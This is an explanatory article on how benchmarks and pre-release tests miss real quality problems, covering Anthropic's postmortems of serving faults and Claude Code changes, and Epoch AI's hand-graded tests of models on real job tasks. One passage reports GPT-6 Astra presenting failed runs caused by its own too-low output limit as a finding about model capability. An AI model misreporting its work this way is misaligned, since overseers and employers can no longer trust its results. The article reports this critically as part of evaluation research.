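An assistant can also get worse after release without any change to the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models:

- From 5 August, the system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
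- From 25 August, an error on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A change to how Claude picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users before it makes such changes. It reports that these evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result would miss extra errors that the model corrects along the way, but users would notice the extra time and the odd intermediate steps.

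An average score can hide a fault like the routing error. Suppose the wrong server makes an answer 10 percentage points more likely to be wrong. If 0.8% of requests go there, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. At 16%, the share in the worst hour, it falls by 1.6 points. A 500-question regression check in which one answer in ten changes between runs needs a fall of about 2.8 points to reach statistical significance, so it would probably miss the fault even in that hour.

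Some users had a much worse experience than average because once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's next requests there too. In the example, a user stuck on the wrong server would have lost ten points of accuracy, while the average would hardly have moved. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

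The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and at first the reports looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". It promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. A benchmark run on a separate, healthy server can't detect a routing error in those systems.

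The company also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that from the account, although its unusually detailed technical description of the three faults makes the rest of the explanation easier to believe.

### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It describes three changes made in March and April 2026, each of which pre-release evaluations missed for a different reason.

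On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Evaluations showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic judged that users would accept the tradeoff. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The evaluations had detected the drop in quality but couldn't show how much it would matter to users.

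On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had made earlier decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Most benchmarks run a task from start to finish without an hour's break, so adding more questions to them wouldn't have exposed the bug.

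On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regressions. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

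A 3% drop on one of several evaluations could be due to chance, and Anthropic gives neither the number of evaluations nor a margin of error. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in two models, though related models tested on the same questions aren't fully independent evidence. Acting on weak evidence was reasonable here because removing one line of a prompt is easy. Undoing a change that had taken months of training would be harder to justify on the same evidence.

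Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. That should help catch faults like the one in idle sessions, since few test designers think to include all the ways people leave their work and come back to it.

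### Top benchmark scores and real work

A high benchmark score can hide how far a model falls short on real work, even without a fault like those found in the earlier cases. Researchers at Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks from their own jobs and grading the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

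The previous round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Epoch AI says each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, without human help. Its October articles don't give the number of graders or how often two graders agreed, so it's hard to judge how much a score depends on the grader.

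With so few tasks, only a large gap between two models would be convincing. Suppose one model averaged 15 points more than another on 11 tasks, and the difference varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the average difference would be 30 / √11, or about 9 points, and the 95% margin about 20, so the 15-point gap would not be statistically significant. In the October round, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% and had similar index scores of 166 and 169.

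A score of 65% means only that the work met 65% of the items on the graders' list. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that an employer would still reject or revise every one of those tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about what the models could do. A benchmark that supplied the experiment and asked only for the analysis would not have exposed this mistake.

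Hong and colleagues suggest reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with older ones, without asking whether the work is good enough for an employer. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to score well on the benchmark. In October the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had drawn a simple one.

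Hand grading has its own selection problem. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that a model could take over.

Results on realistic tasks also vary by field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. A company that mostly needs charts and short research reports would learn more from Epoch's small test than from an average that includes chip design and trading.
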